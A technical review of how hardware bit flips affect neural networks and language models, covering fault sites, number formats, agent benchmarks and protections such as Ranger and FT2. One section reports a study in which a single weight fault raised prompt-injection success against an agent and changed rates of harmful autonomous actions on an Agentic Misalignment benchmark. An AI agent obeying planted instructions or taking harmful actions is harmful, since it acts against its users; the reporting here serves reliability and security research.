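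Chai and colleagues count wrong outputs per fault that altered a component's result, whereas Wen and colleagues apply the same error rate to every bit, so larger components receive more flips. The feed-forward weights receive the most because they typically make up over 60% of the parameters. The effect of a wrong weight also depends on how much of the computation uses it. A wrong feed-forward weight affects every token, while a wrong weight in the lm_head affects the score of only one vocabulary entry. A wrong number in the embeddings has no effect unless its token appears in the text.

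### Errors in the stored context

The KV cache takes up a growing share of memory as the text gets longer. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that flipping bits directly in the cache lowered accuracy on ARC by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, less than flipping bits in the weights. Flips in keys and values did almost equal harm in Phi, leaving accuracy at 84.16% and 84.28% respectively.

Some blocks seemed much more sensitive than others. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with flips in the cache of block 8 and 73.33% with flips in the cache of block 9. The researchers suggest that block 9 stores more important context. However, the percentages match 99/120 and 88/120, so each may come from as few as 120 runs, with a difference of only 11 runs between the blocks.

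*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) tested every bit position in stored values for Qwen3-8B, which uses BF16. The flips were in a part of the prompt that many requests share. A trial counted as a collapse if every response changed and the text became incoherent.

| Bit flipped | Responses changed | Collapses in 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
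| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 |
| Third-highest exponent bit | 56.9% | 24 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, the responses almost always stayed coherent. Across all positions, 176 of 2,400 flips (7.3%) caused a collapse. That seems severe compared with the losses of less than a point in the LLMFI experiment, but the number format may explain much of the difference, because a flip can produce a far larger value in BF16 than in FP16.

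A corrupted cache also does more harm if the model still has to process the rest of the prompt. In their later paper, Yamamoto and Matsuura compared requests whose text was new with requests whose text was already in the cache. The flip changed more responses when the text was new, because the model computed that text's keys and values from the corrupted context.

### Bit position and number format

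The highest exponent bit is also the most sensitive one in activations. In the LLMFI experiments, flipping it during prefill lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%. The paper reports accuracies of 80.46% to 92.89% for flips in the other bit positions, but the upper figure is probably a misprint, since it is well above the fault-free accuracy.

A loss of 21.2 points at one of 16 bit positions is enough to lower the average over all positions by 1.3 points. The researchers measured almost the same loss (1.29 points) for random bits in the same model, task and stage, so the highest exponent bit could account for nearly all the average harm in this case.

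Chai and colleagues found a similar peak in 32-bit registers. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low bits. Crash rates, by contrast, were mostly between 10% and 30% across all the bit positions they tested.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks number formats from most to least resilient as quantised integers, FP16, FP32 and BF16. It attributes BF16's poor result to its large exponent. FP32 also has an 8-bit exponent, but a random flip is half as likely to hit it because the number has 32 bits instead of 16. FP32 weights also take up twice as much memory, so they undergo twice as many flips at the same rate per bit, and FP32's advantage per flip over BF16 may disappear in operation.

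### Mixture-of-experts models and double flips

The researchers also compared Phi-3.5-mini with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters. Computation faults did similar harm in both. Memory faults during prefill lowered the larger model's score by 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, and the smaller model's by 1.38 and 2.33. The researchers explain that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tasks, so many bit flips landed in weights that the model didn't use.

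This advantage is also per flip. The mixture-of-experts model has 11 times as many parameters, so at the same flip rate per bit it would have 11 times as many flips and lose five to seven times as much accuracy in total. The router, which selects the experts, is less resilient than the rest of the model because a single error in it can send a token to the wrong experts, but it contains less than 0.1% of the parameters.

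The researchers also flipped two bits in the same weight of Phi during prefill. Average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. They call the resilience to two flips slightly lower than to one. The second flip raised the accuracy loss from 1.6 points to 3.6. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include the highest exponent bit, and that higher likelihood alone would raise the loss to about 3.1 points.

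## Language models: tasks, written answers and agents

Researchers disagree about whether language models withstand hardware faults. Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) tested five models and found them "quite resilient to transient faults overall". Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected over 13 million faults into newer models and concluded that these models "are not truly resilient to random bit-flips".

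### The case for resilience

In *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards, with 39 to 223 million parameters. PubMedBERT answered medical questions, CodeBERT completed code, T5 translated, RoBERTa judged whether a text was positive or negative, and GPT-2 continued a text. According to a summary of the paper, they injected more than 210,000 faults, each flipping one bit in a floating-point instruction on a CPU. The SDC rate, the share of faults that corrupted the output, ranged from 0.2% to 1.9% and averaged 0.9%.

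They left out faults in caches and stored weights because ECC usually protects these, and faults in the control logic because those usually cause crashes. Flips in high exponent bits caused most of the corrupted outputs. The rate of corrupted outputs varied widely between inputs to the same model, and question answering was generally more vulnerable than filling in a missing word.

Some of the corrupted outputs were harmless. *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, a University of British Columbia project page, describes T5 translating "The House rose and observed a minute's silence" into French. Without a fault, the translation began with "L'Assemblée". One fault changed this to "Le Parlement", which keeps the meaning. Another produced "zaharie a eu l'occasion de s'exprimer", roughly "zaharie had the opportunity to speak". Errors like this are hard to filter out because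 the sentence is grammatical.

### The case against

Sun and colleagues object that the earlier study used small models and only 10 inputs per dataset, and that matching outputs word for word may not show whether an answer is still correct. They mainly tested Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on nine datasets. In each run they flipped one or two bits in a computed value, or two bits in a stored weight. They chose two flips for weights because error-correcting memory (ECC) would correct a single flip, although SECDED, a form of ECC, would normally detect two. A computation fault occurred while the model was generating one randomly chosen token, but a faulty weight stayed wrong for the whole answer.

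Each loss is a percentage of the fault-free score, so a drop from 80% to 76% counts as a loss of 5%. The average loss was 2.28% and the largest was 13.09%.

| Task | Average loss over all fault types |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.04% |
| All five multiple-choice datasets | 1.65% |
| All four written tasks | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, written) | 3.85% |

The other written tasks were translating German into English, summarising articles and answering questions about a passage. TruthfulQA's loss is close to zero partly because computation faults raised its scores considerably, offsetting the harm from memory faults.

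### How much the metric explains

Agarwal and colleagues found few harmful faults even though they required answers to match word for word. That metric counts even a harmless synonym as a corruption, so it should give a higher rate than a test of correctness, as it did in Napolean and colleagues' medical-question experiment. Short answers may partly explain the low rate, because a fault has fewer chances to change a one-word answer than a long solution.

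The type of fault probably matters more. On GSM8K, memory faults lowered the score by 13.09% in Qwen and 9.36% in Falcon, but the average loss over both models and all three fault types was only 3.85%. If the six combinations of model and fault type count equally, their losses add up to 6 × 3.85 = 23.1%. The two memory-fault losses add up to 22.45%, which leaves 0.65% for the four combinations with computation faults, or less than 0.2% each on average. Agarwal and colleagues tested only computation faults, and the newer data support their conclusion for arithmetic.

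The two groups also injected faults at different points. Agarwal (2023), in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults*, argues that tools which corrupt the output of a whole operation make networks look less resilient than they are, because not every fault reaches that output. UBC reports that one such tool underestimated reliability by a factor of 3.5 on average, compared with injection into individual instructions. Sun and colleagues corrupt the outputs of operations, so their computation faults may be harsher than those in the earlier study. However, the factor of 3.5 comes from six machine-learning programs and may not apply to large language models. Chai and colleagues also injected faults into GPU instructions, and 21.7% of their runs were abnormal, so this method doesn't always give low rates.

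### Why written answers lose more

In the multiple-choice tests, the model scores each option, and the one with the highest score is its answer. A small error may change the scores without changing which option scores highest. In a written answer, one wrong token can affect all the later ones. This may only make a translation slightly worse, but it can ruin a calculation. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, which made the final answer wrong.

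Guessing probably accounts for some of the difference too. Suppose a model scores 70% on both types of test, and one fault in ten makes it produce nonsense. In those runs, it still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by chance, but no written arithmetic. Its average falls to 65.5% on the four-option questions and 63% on the arithmetic, relative losses of 6.4% and 10%. The same faults appear more harmful in the written task, even if errors don't build up from one token to the next.

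*Not All Errors Are Equal* also found larger losses in written tasks than in multiple-choice ones. Based on its scores, a memory fault during prefill caused an average relative loss of 1.6% across nine multiple-choice tasks and 6.5% across four written tasks.

### Memory faults and the highest exponent bit

Sun and colleagues found that memory faults were consistently more harmful than computation faults, and attributed this to how the errors spread. When a model processes a prompt, each row of a layer's output belongs to one token. A memory fault that changes a weight corrupts one number in every row, and the next layer spreads the error to all the other numbers. A computation fault corrupts one number in one row, and the error at first spreads only within that row.

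The results in *Not All Errors Are Equal* partly differ, with memory faults doing less harm than computation faults at the first token of a multiple-choice answer. The two studies are easier to compare during prefill, when the model processes the whole question at once, because Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice tests also work this way. At that stage, memory faults lowered the average score more than computation faults in seven of the nine multiple-choice tasks.

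Most of the harm that memory faults did to Qwen may come from flips in one bit position, the highest exponent bit. If two random bits flip in a 16-bit weight, the chance that this bit is one of them is 2/16, or 12.5%. With memory faults, Qwen wrote distorted text, such as repeated or meaningless tokens, in 13.28% of its GSM8K runs, and its score fell by 13.09%. The closeness of these three percentages suggests that flipping the highest exponent bit in almost any weight ruins the answer.

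The results by bit position are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues grouped the distorted outputs by the highest bit flipped, which in most cases was the sign bit or the highest exponent bit. The sign-bit group includes runs in which the highest exponent bit also flipped, so the sign bit may not have caused the distortion.

The loss also depends on the number format. Sun and colleagues found that BF16, which they describe as Qwen's original format, was more vulnerable than FP16 or FP32. Versions of Qwen with 4-bit or 8-bit weights kept nearly 100% of their fault-free performance after two bit flips in a weight. *Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks the formats in the same order, but used FP16 and single flips for its main tests. This may be why its memory faults lowered GSM8K scores by only about 3% on average.

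### What accuracy leaves out

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy can make a model look resilient even when its text has become worse. They divide wrong answers into distorted ones and subtly wrong ones, which are fluent but contain an error. Computation faults distorted only 0.89% to 1.21% of Qwen's GSM8K answers and less than 0.1% of Falcon's. Most wrong answers were subtly wrong in every case except Qwen with memory faults.

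This doesn't necessarily mean that faults mostly cause subtle errors. Sun and colleagues count an answer as corrupted if it differs from the correct answer, not from the model's fault-free answer. Taken literally, this definition includes problems the model would get wrong without any faults, and those wrong answers would usually be fluent. In Qwen with memory faults, there are enough distorted answers to account for the whole loss of accuracy.

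Accuracy counts a page of repeated symbols and an arithmetic mistake as equally wrong, although a user is far more likely to notice the first. It can also miss damage to the steps of a solution if the final number is still correct. The model doesn't write any text in the multiple-choice tests, so accuracy on them can't show whether faults affect its writing.

An average quality score for translations or summaries is also hard to interpret, because a 2% drop could mean that two texts in 100 are useless or that every text is slightly worse. Sun and colleagues give examples of damaged text, but their breakdown covers only GSM8K and doesn't show how often answers that still count as correct have become worse to read.

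### Recovery through reasoning and beam search

A model that writes out its reasoning (chain of thought) can sometimes correct an error before giving its answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by running Qwen and Falcon on GSM8K both with their usual reasoning and with instructions to output only the final number. With reasoning, scores stayed close to 100% of the fault-free level after computation faults and around 90% after memory faults. Both models lost more accuracy when they answered directly.

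Written arithmetic (GSM8K) was the most vulnerable task, but reasoning reduced the harm that a given fault did on it. For computation faults, the comparison between answers with and without reasoning was not quite equal, because with reasoning the faults struck only the reasoning and never the final answer.

Reasoning also takes longer, so there is more time for faults to occur. A model that writes 200 tokens instead of five does roughly 40 times as much computation after reading the prompt. Answers may therefore be no more reliable overall, even if reasoning could make each fault less harmful. Whether the model recovers also depends on which token the fault changes, as the sensitive decoding steps in *Not All Errors Are Equal* suggest.

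Beam search can also help a model recover from a fault. It keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities, so it can drop one that a fault has made unlikely, whereas greedy search commits to one token at each step. Sun and colleagues compared greedy search with a beam of six candidates under computation faults that flipped two bits. Beam search was more resilient for two models trained specifically for translation or summarising, but for general models the differences were not statistically significant. Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and adding more mainly increased the running time.

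Beam search probably helps less against memory faults, because every candidate depends on the same wrong weight. Sun and colleagues left memory faults out of this test because these faults affect every step and would dominate the results.

### Fine-tuning, experts and model size

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, may also help. A version of Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned for summarising lost less quality from memory faults than the original. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have strengthened the model's ability to keep sentences fluent and well structured. Results from one pair of models don't establish that fine-tuning helps in general.

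The two studies' results differ for mixture-of-experts models on multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues found that an 18.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was slightly less resilient than the dense (single-network) Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice questions, but more resilient when translating or answering questions in writing. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Phi's mixture-of-experts version was more resilient to memory faults on multiple-choice questions too.

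Sun and colleagues' model sends each token to two of eight experts, so about a quarter of the tokens use a faulty expert directly. They argue that the error then spreads to the other tokens and changes which experts the later layers select. A multiple-choice question usually takes only one pass, so all the damage affects the answer. In a longer answer, many later tokens don't use the faulty expert. *Not All Errors Are Equal* emphasises that most faults occur in experts that the model isn't using.

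Both effects could occur, and their balance may depend on the model. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits instead of one. Their mixture model was an "uncensored" version that a user had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so it may differ from the dense model in more than its use of experts. Each study compared only one pair of models.

They do agree that the router is sensitive. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in its weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. At least one output token changed in 47.4% of those runs, or about 37% of all runs. Many of the changed tokens must have done little harm, because the two translation scores fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%.

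Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that model size had no clear effect on error resilience. Agarwal and colleagues had found higher rates of silent data corruption (SDC) in larger models, but only when the task was to fill in a missing word.

### Agents and the cost of a fault

An agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as changing the settings of a device. It often reads the result of one action before choosing the next, so it may notice and correct an error or base later actions on it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, a study from October 2026, tested this with 218 tasks and 6,814 runs. About 4,300 of the runs had two flipped bits in one random weight, which stayed wrong throughout the run while the tools worked normally. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B.

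On HomeBench, a test of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 5.6%. The average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Most of the extra text came from what the researchers call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. Across all three benchmarks, output grew by 38.0%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the increase.

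Most of the extra computation came from runs that failed, although the abstract attributes it to agents recovering from their mistakes. Agents can't retry after an error on HomeBench because it gives them only one turn. On AgentDojo, the only benchmark with several turns, output grew by just 5.6%, and the number of turns fell by 5.1% because token storms often ended the run early.

### How often agents recovered

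The researchers measured recovery on AgentDojo as the share of runs with a given error in which the agent still completed the user's task.

| Model | Token storms: rate | Token storms: recovery | Malformed tool calls: rate | Malformed tool calls: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

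Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed call by detecting that nothing had changed and issuing a corrected call, or by comparing the call with the tool's required format and fixing the mismatch. A token storm contains no valid action, so AgentDojo ends the run. The zero recovery rate for token storms thus partly reflects the benchmark's rules. A system that retried might do better, especially if it reloaded the weights first.

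Without faults, Qwen3.6 succeeded on 56% of the tasks, Qwen3.8 on 51% and Granite on 32%. Even an agent that corrected every malformed call would therefore probably fail many tasks for other reasons. Qwen3.6's recovery rate of 24.4% is a little under half its success rate without faults.

The paper defines the malformed-call rate in two ways, as a share of runs and as a share of all tool calls. The first definition doesn't fit the results for Qwen3.8, which completed 57% of tasks when faults were present. If 61.4% of runs had a malformed call and 25.9% of those runs succeeded, they would add 15.9 points to the success rate, and the total would be only 54.5% even if every other run succeeded. The rate is therefore more likely a share of tool calls. Qwen3.8 may also make many malformed calls without faults, since its success rate didn't fall when faults were present.

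Some faults produced well-formed actions with the wrong content, such as a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction or a message escalated to the wrong place. A format check would accept all of these. The researchers describe such faults as few but do not measure their frequency.

### Security and harmful actions

AgentDojo also tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. For this comparison, the researchers used pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without a fault, so that an agent wouldn't count as secure just because a fault had left it unable to do the task. The other benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, tests whether a model takes harmful actions when making consequential decisions on its own.

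| Model | Successful attacks, without → with fault | Harmful actions, without → with fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

The average success rate of attacks barely changed, but a single fault can still raise it substantially. The researchers chose one fault that had let an attack succeed and repeated it on every AgentDojo task. The attack success rate against Qwen3.6 rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in the part of the benchmark based on the messaging service Slack. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 56.0% to 58.0%, so a check of its normal performance would not have revealed the problem.

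The researchers selected this fault for its effect, so it shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. If one fault in 100 raised attack success by 12 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.12 points.

Harmful actions became more common in Qwen3.6, by 8.9 points, and less common in the other two models. A second measure, a classifier's judgement of the behaviour, changed in the same directions. The percentages are consistent with about 90 faulty runs per model. With so few runs, chance could explain even Qwen3.6's rise, and the falls in the other two models would amount to only one or two runs each.

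The researchers call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs. Their results for ordinary AgentDojo tasks suggest that this variation is large. With faults, the completion rate fell by 3.7 points in Qwen3.6 and 3.6 points in Granite, but rose by 6 points in Qwen3.8. Random damage to a weight is unlikely to make an agent that much better, so a drop of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence of harm.

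## What happens when only the critical parts are protected

If a small part of a network carries most of the risk, protecting that part should prevent far more failures than its size suggests. Suppose an engineer protects 5% of the neurons perfectly and then injects random faults into the whole network. If the number of wrong answers falls by 60%, the risk is concentrated in those neurons. If it falls by only 5%, either the risk is evenly spread or the engineer chose the wrong neurons. Protecting a random 5% for comparison would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

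Methods that suppress large values everywhere can't test whether failures are concentrated in a few critical neurons. If the highest exponent bit is the dangerous one, and equally so in every neuron, limiting the size of every activation could prevent nearly all the failures even though protecting 5% of the neurons would prevent only 5%.

### Computing selected neurons more than once

Triple modular redundancy computes a result three times and keeps the value that at least two copies agree on. Doing this for a whole network adds 200% to the computation. In *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2022) triplicated only 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the neurons in four image classifiers. They chose the neurons with the largest average outputs, a measure of importance rather than vulnerability. To offset the added computation, they removed an equal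 number of the lowest-ranked neurons. The table gives the net increase in computation from triplicating 5%.

| Network | Neurons | Memory | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 188,000 | +22.56% | +0.12% |
| ResNet-32 | 303,000 | +15.45% | −0.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 578,000 | +0.04% | −0.87% |
| DenseNet-161 | 926,000 | +0.01% | −0.76% |

Computation hardly changed because the triplicated neurons were mostly in early layers, where each one takes few multiplications. A neuron in DenseNet-161's first layer takes 27, while one in its deeper layers can take 18,576.

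The main test of the benefit favours the method because Ruospo and colleagues set neurons to zero in the order of their own ranking. With the top 5% of neurons triplicated, the first 5% to fail were all protected, so accuracy stayed level up to that point. In DenseNet-161, it was still above 80% with 8% of the neurons failing. The test shows that the voting works, but not how many random faults it would make harmless.

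They also put random 32-bit values into randomly chosen neurons of ResNet-32, and the protected versions kept more of their accuracy. This test is fairer, but it doesn't include a comparison with protecting a random 5% of the neurons. Triplicating any 5% corrects one random fault in 20, so accuracy would improve somewhat even if all neurons were equally vulnerable.

Duplication takes less computation than triplication but only detects errors. The system computes a value twice and runs the network again if the results differ. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed this for the most vulnerable feature maps, and Chen and colleagues report that it covers about 60% of silent corruptions for 30% more computation. Duplicating everything would add 100%, so a 30% overhead would cover about 30% of the corruptions if the risk were spread evenly. By these figures, the duplicated operations are on average 3.5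 times as risky as the rest, but the unprotected operations still cause about 40% of the corruptions.

### Hardening the latches that hold sensitive bits

Chip designers can make a latch less sensitive to particle strikes by adding circuitry to it. Li and colleagues considered three designs in their 2017 paper:

| Latch design | Area compared with an ordinary latch | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
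| Strike suppression | 1.15 times | 6.3 times |
| Redundant node | 2 times | 37 times |
| Triplicated | 3.5 times | 1,000,000 times |

One study used a model to choose the best design for each latch, based on how often a flip in that bit changed AlexNet's answer. The resulting mix cuts the latches' failure rate by a factor of 100 and adds about 20% to the latch area in 16-bit floating point, or 25% in 16-bit fixed point. If every latch were equally sensitive, the smallest mix of the same designs that achieved this reduction would add about 195%.

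The saving is strong evidence that vulnerability to faults is concentrated in certain bit positions rather than in certain neurons. A latch that holds a high exponent bit holds it for every neuron its processing engine computes, so hardening that latch protects all of them.

These figures are calculated, not measured on a hardened chip, and they cover only the latches. When the accelerator runs AlexNet in 16-bit floating point, the latches contribute 0.009 FIT, while Li and colleagues estimate 2.63 FIT for the accelerator in that format. Hardening the latches therefore makes little difference until ECC or another method protects the buffers.

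### Range checks on activations

Li and colleagues propose a lower-overhead way to protect the buffers. Before deployment, they run the network on representative inputs, record the smallest and largest activation in each layer, and widen this range by 10% at both ends. For AlexNet's first layer, the limits become about −761 and 729. During operation, the host processor checks each layer's outputs while they wait in the global buffer, and a value outside the limits raises an alarm.

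In 180,000 fault injections on AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, the detector caught an average of 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer (its recall). Its average precision was 90.21%, but Li and colleagues define precision unusually, as one minus the share of injected faults that are harmless but raise an alarm. If 100 of 10,000 injected faults were harmful, the detector would catch about 92 of them and also flag 979 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be justified.

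The 2025 retrospective gives the same two results, 90.2% and 92.5%, but describes them as averages over the three floating-point formats. According to the 2017 paper, the averages also include wide-range 32-bit fixed point, and the number of injections fits the 2017 description. The retrospective also omits "one minus" from its definition of precision, which as written would give a precision of about 10%.

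The detector's benefit depends on the number format, which the averages don't show. For the whole accelerator, the detector would lower the failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT in 32-bit floating point (96%), but only from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT in 16-bit (70%). Errors can't grow as large in the 16-bit format, so more of the harmful ones probably stay within the normal range. Li and colleagues left ConvNet and two of the fixed-point formats out of the test because harmful errors in those cases seldom produce unusual values.

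An alarm also takes time to handle, because the network has to run again to get a correct answer. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the detector, it detected 99.5% of silent corruptions but added 74.48% to the computation. Their example is a self-driving car that must process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds with a detection network that takes 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves time for less than 30% more computation.

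### Clipping large values

Chen and colleagues designed Ranger to correct faulty values instead of reporting them. It uses about 20% of the training data to find the largest normal activation in each layer, and replaces anything larger with that limit.

The earlier neuron has a correct value of 0.5, a margin of 1.5 and a sensitivity difference of 0.03. A fault raises its value to 32,768, which shifts the scores by 983 and changes the answer. If the layer's limit is 20, Ranger replaces 32,768 with 20. The remaining error of 19.5 shifts the scores by 19.5 × 0.03 = 0.585, so the answer stays the same. The answer would still change on a blurred picture with a margin of 0.5, or if the sensitivity difference were above about 0.077 (1.5 / 19.5).

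Clipping only at the activation functions can let large errors from the operations between them through. In an example from the paper, the first activation layer has a limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. A fault in the max pooling between them turns 2 into 1,026, and the second limit only reduces this to 1,000. Max pooling can't normally output more than its largest input, so Ranger applies the limit of 10 there too. It does the same for average pooling and for operations that reshape or join sets of activations.

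Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six classifiers and two steering networks, Comma and Dave, in 32-bit fixed point. For the steering networks, the rates are averages over four limits on steering deviation, from 15° to 120°.

| Network | Harmful faults without Ranger | With Ranger | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34 times |
| Comma | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50 times |
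| Dave | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8 times |

Dave outputs the steering angle in radians, through a function that turns small input errors into large errors in the angle. Chen and colleagues retrained it to output degrees, and the paper's overall average for steering networks, which fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, appears to use the retrained version.

Ranger did not lower the accuracy of any of the eight networks. It increased arithmetic operations by 0.53% but measured running time by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. It also worked when two to five bits flipped in different values, lowering the classifiers' average rate from 47.55% to 0.87%.

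The improvement factors depend on the high starting rates. The retrospective gives rates of about 0.1% to 1% for classifiers in 32-bit fixed point, so something particular to this experiment must explain the 14.92%. Chen and colleagues also used only ten inputs per network and left out faults in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help. They suggest duplicating that layer, which accounts for only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16.

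Ranger prevents a larger share of failures than selective duplication with a small fraction of the overhead, and it does so without identifying any critical neurons. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from methods that look for sensitive neurons. Ranger's success is evidence that most harmful errors are large, but Ranger would be just as likely to succeed if every neuron were equally vulnerable.

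However, clipping may concentrate the remaining risk in fewer neurons, because an error of 32,767 in almost any neuron can change the network's answer, while an error of 19.5 can do so only in a fairly sensitive one. Selective protection might therefore work better after clipping than on its own, but Chen and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Setting large values to zero

Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, studied faults in stored weights, and replaced suspicious activations with zero instead of the limit. With a threshold *T*, their version of ReLU is

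*f*(*x*) = *x* if 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *T*, and 0 otherwise

The method starts with the threshold *T* at the largest activation seen on a sample of validation images. It then injects faults at several rates and searches for the *T* that gives the largest area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. The best threshold was always below the largest normal activation, so the method removes some correct values in order to remove more faulty ones.

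The tests used versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 that sort pictures into ten classes, with fault-free accuracies of 72.8% and 82.8%. At 5 flips per 10 million bits, AlexNet averaged 51.16% without protection and 69.36% with it. Protection raised VGG-16's accuracy by 69.49 percentage points at that rate, so the unprotected network must have been close to guessing. At a tenth of that fault rate, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 13.66% in its worst unprotected run but stayed near 72.8% in every protected run.

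When Chen and colleagues set out-of-range values in VGG16 to zero, the network misclassified three of five pictures. Five pictures are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the best replacement value probably depends on the fault. If a fault turns a correct activation of 18 into 4,608, clipping it to 20 leaves an error of 2, while setting it to zero leaves an error of 18.

Setting huge activations to zero may work better than clipping them when a weight is faulty, because a faulty weight can produce a whole feature map of huge values. Suppose a fault inflates 1,000 activations that should be 0.5, and each has a sensitivity difference of 0.0003. Clipping them all to 20 shifts the scores by a combined 1,000 × 19.5 × 0.0003 = 5.85, enough to overcome a margin of 1.5. Setting them to zero shifts the scores by only 0.15.

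### Critical layers in language models

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FT2* that Ranger was much less effective on language models. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters on questions about a passage, multilingual questions and arithmetic problems. They injected computation faults in 16-bit floating point and counted a fault as harmful only if it made the answer wrong. On average, 2.83% of faults were harmful with Ranger, compared with 0.25% with their own method, FT2. FT2 reduced the rate of harmful faults by an average of 92.92%, which implies that about 3.5% of faults were harmful without protection. Ranger therefore prevented only about a fifth of the failures.

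Sun, Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to Ranger clipping only the outputs of activation functions. Most projections in a transformer block have no activation function after them, so an error in the down-projection's output, for example, goes straight into the residual connection.

To find out which projections need protection, researchers clipped the outputs of all projections except one, leaving out each in turn. In GPTJ-6B, 0.29% to 0.38% of faults were harmful when the Q, K or first feed-forward projection was unclipped, compared with 0.75% to 1.82% for the V, O or second feed-forward projection. From these results they derived a rule that can be applied without fault injection, which is that a projection is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next projection.

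Part of the explanation is the size of the values a layer outputs when there is no fault. The conference slides for FT2 show that flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1.586 into "not a number" but turns 0.01673 into 1,096. FT2 replaces "not a number" with zero, and the residual connection supplies most of the missing information. The critical projections mostly output values close to zero, which the same flip turns into huge numbers.

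By this rule, three of the six projections in OPT and GPTJ blocks are critical, as are four of the seven in Llama blocks. The critical projections produce about a third of all projection output values in OPT-6.7B and 55% in Llama2-7B. Protecting them prevents 93% of the failures, which suggests that failures are moderately concentrated in certain types of layer. This may overestimate the concentration, because clipping in a critical layer also reduces errors that arrive from unprotected layers.

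Protecting only the critical layers saves little time. FT2 adds 3.42% to the running time on average and 8.91% at most. Sun, Zhu and colleagues put the figure for protecting every layer at "nearly 2×", which probably means twice this overhead, not twice the running time.

### Limits taken from the first token

Ranger's other problem is finding the limits. Running 20% of a training set through a language model took up to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with about an hour for VGG16. The training data may also not be available. With limits from other datasets, OPT-6.7B gave 1.09% to 1.81% fewer correct answers even without faults. In unprotected models, a single flipped bit makes 0.92% to 3.03% of answers wrong. Unsuitable limits affect every run, not only those with a fault, so this protection could easily do more harm than the faults.

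FT2 avoids the problem by recording the smallest and largest values in each critical layer while the model processes the prompt and produces the first token. It then doubles these limits and applies them to the later tokens. Without the doubling, protection made Qwen2-7B's arithmetic worse than no protection, because the limits cut off normal values. Widening the limits by a quarter fixed most of this. Limits from 20% of the training data left 0.204% of faults harmful, only slightly better than the 0.25% left by the doubled first-token limits.

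FT2 clips out-of-range values to the limit instead of setting them to zero because language models normally produce some very large values. In one layer of Vicuna-7B, most values are near zero but a few are in the thousands. Setting one of these large values to zero would do much the same damage as removing a super weight.

While the model produces the first token, FT2 has no limits to apply and can only replace "not a number" values with zero. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the first token took less than 9% of the running time in their tests, where models wrote 60 or 180 tokens per answer. But when a model reads a long document and gives a one-word answer, most of the computation happens before the first token is complete, so most computation faults would occur without full protection.

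### Protecting the exponent bits

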